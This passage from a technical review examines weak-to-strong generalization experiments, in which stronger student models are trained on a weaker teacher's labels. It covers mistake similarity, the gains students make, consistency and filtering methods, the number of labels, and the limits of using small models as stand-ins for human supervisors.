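Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. In a two-class task, two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the examples. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

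The student gained more on tasks where it was less similar to its teacher, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But much of that correlation could reflect the difference in accuracy between the two models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for that difference, the correlation fell to −0.35, which they report is still statistically significant. At that level, similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. The 180 training runs also share seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

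The gain here also has a different meaning from the one in the theorems. Goel and colleagues measure it from the student's accuracy before training, which was lower than the teacher's. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Teacher | 79.2 |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5 |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3 |

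The student gained 7.4 points, of which 4.1 only brought it level with the teacher. The theorems describe the other 3.3 points, which correspond to a PGR of about 46%.

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues divided the test examples by whether the teacher and the student trained on correct labels were right. When the teacher was wrong and that student was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided many of the teacher's mistakes. In the reverse case, it was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge gained from the teacher.

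The second figure is weaker evidence than the first. Two models trained on the same correct labels usually make some different mistakes, so a second such model would also get some of these examples right. With two possible answers per question, as in the version of these tasks that Burns and colleagues used, random guessing would score 50%. A comparison with a second model trained on correct labels would show how much the teacher added.

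None of the error bounds includes this similarity, because their disagreement terms concern the student after training. The similarity would still be useful for choosing a teacher, since it can be measured before training. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If this similarity reduces what students can learn from them, replacing a teacher with a more accurate one may help less than the difference in accuracy suggests. Their results show only correlations, and they acknowledge that testing for a causal effect would require making two models less similar without making either less capable.

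### Consistency, coverage and the number of labels

The theorems based on expansion predict that a consistent student can correct its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this on some of the text datasets. They had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for giving the two versions different answers. They found no improvement, whereas consistency penalties had improved accuracy by up to 19 points in Wei and colleagues' image experiments. The students may already have been consistent across rephrasings, or the rephrasings may not have connected the teacher's mistakes to correct labels. Burns and colleagues measured neither possibility in this preliminary experiment. Lang and colleagues' film-review experiment is still the main attempt to estimate expansion for text.

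Burns and colleagues also tried removing doubtful labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the teacher's labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. With better teachers, the loss of data and variety probably outweighed the improvement in label accuracy.

The learned filter in *Trust Functions* achieved better results, but it selected examples that were easier as well as more accurately labelled. The study suggests that easier chess puzzles helped students regardless of label accuracy. To separate the two effects, it included a training set with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered one but about as many wrong labels as an ordinary selection.

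Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, which is equivalent to using a perfect teacher that answers only easy questions. Average accuracy improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse, so low teacher error on labelled examples doesn't guarantee coverage expansion. On text tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the whole test set.

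The student's accuracy also depends on the number of pseudo-labels. In a synthetic experiment, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) used a teacher with 85.1% accuracy. A student trained on 75 of its labels fitted all of them but was only about as accurate as the teacher on new examples. With more labels, students could fit the training set and still improve on the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the effect of the number of labels in linear regression, including cases where student and teacher use the same class of functions. An experiment that compares teachers should therefore give each student the same number of labels.

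### Limits of these experiments

The main results don't isolate the effect of teacher error on student error, because a smaller teacher usually has a higher error rate but also makes different mistakes and leaves a larger gap to the student. Only the experiments with a fixed error rate separate these effects, and most of those use artificial mistakes. When a theorem assumes a limit on the teacher's error in each class, average accuracy isn't enough to check that assumption. Burns and colleagues replace the names of the text datasets with numbers in their plots, so readers can't check whether success depends on the subject or the type of question.

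The students may also have seen some of the tasks during pretraining. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that the GPT-4 pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in one of their datasets, and the data did include chess games by strong players. A strong student is partly supposed to use what it learned in pretraining, as in Moniri and Hassani's model of hard features. But if the pretraining data contain the answers, the results are weak evidence about tasks that no one has yet solved. The AlexNet experiment reduces this concern, because its students saw no class labels during pretraining and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

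Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to check their students many times while improving their methods, which someone with only a weak teacher could not do. They tuned the settings on smaller models and eight of the text datasets, and held out the largest model and about half of the datasets. The text results for the largest student are therefore less likely to depend on tuning, although the confidence loss still relied on knowing that the classes were balanced.

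The hardest limitation to remove is that a small model stands in for a human supervisor. Large models had difficulty copying the mistakes of smaller ones, which helped them improve on their teachers. They may copy human mistakes much more easily, because pretraining on human writing gives them extensive practice in predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. PGR was near zero when the question included the teacher's answer, which shows how much could be lost. They suggest a more direct test, in which schoolchildren of about eight or nine would label the training data for a strong model.
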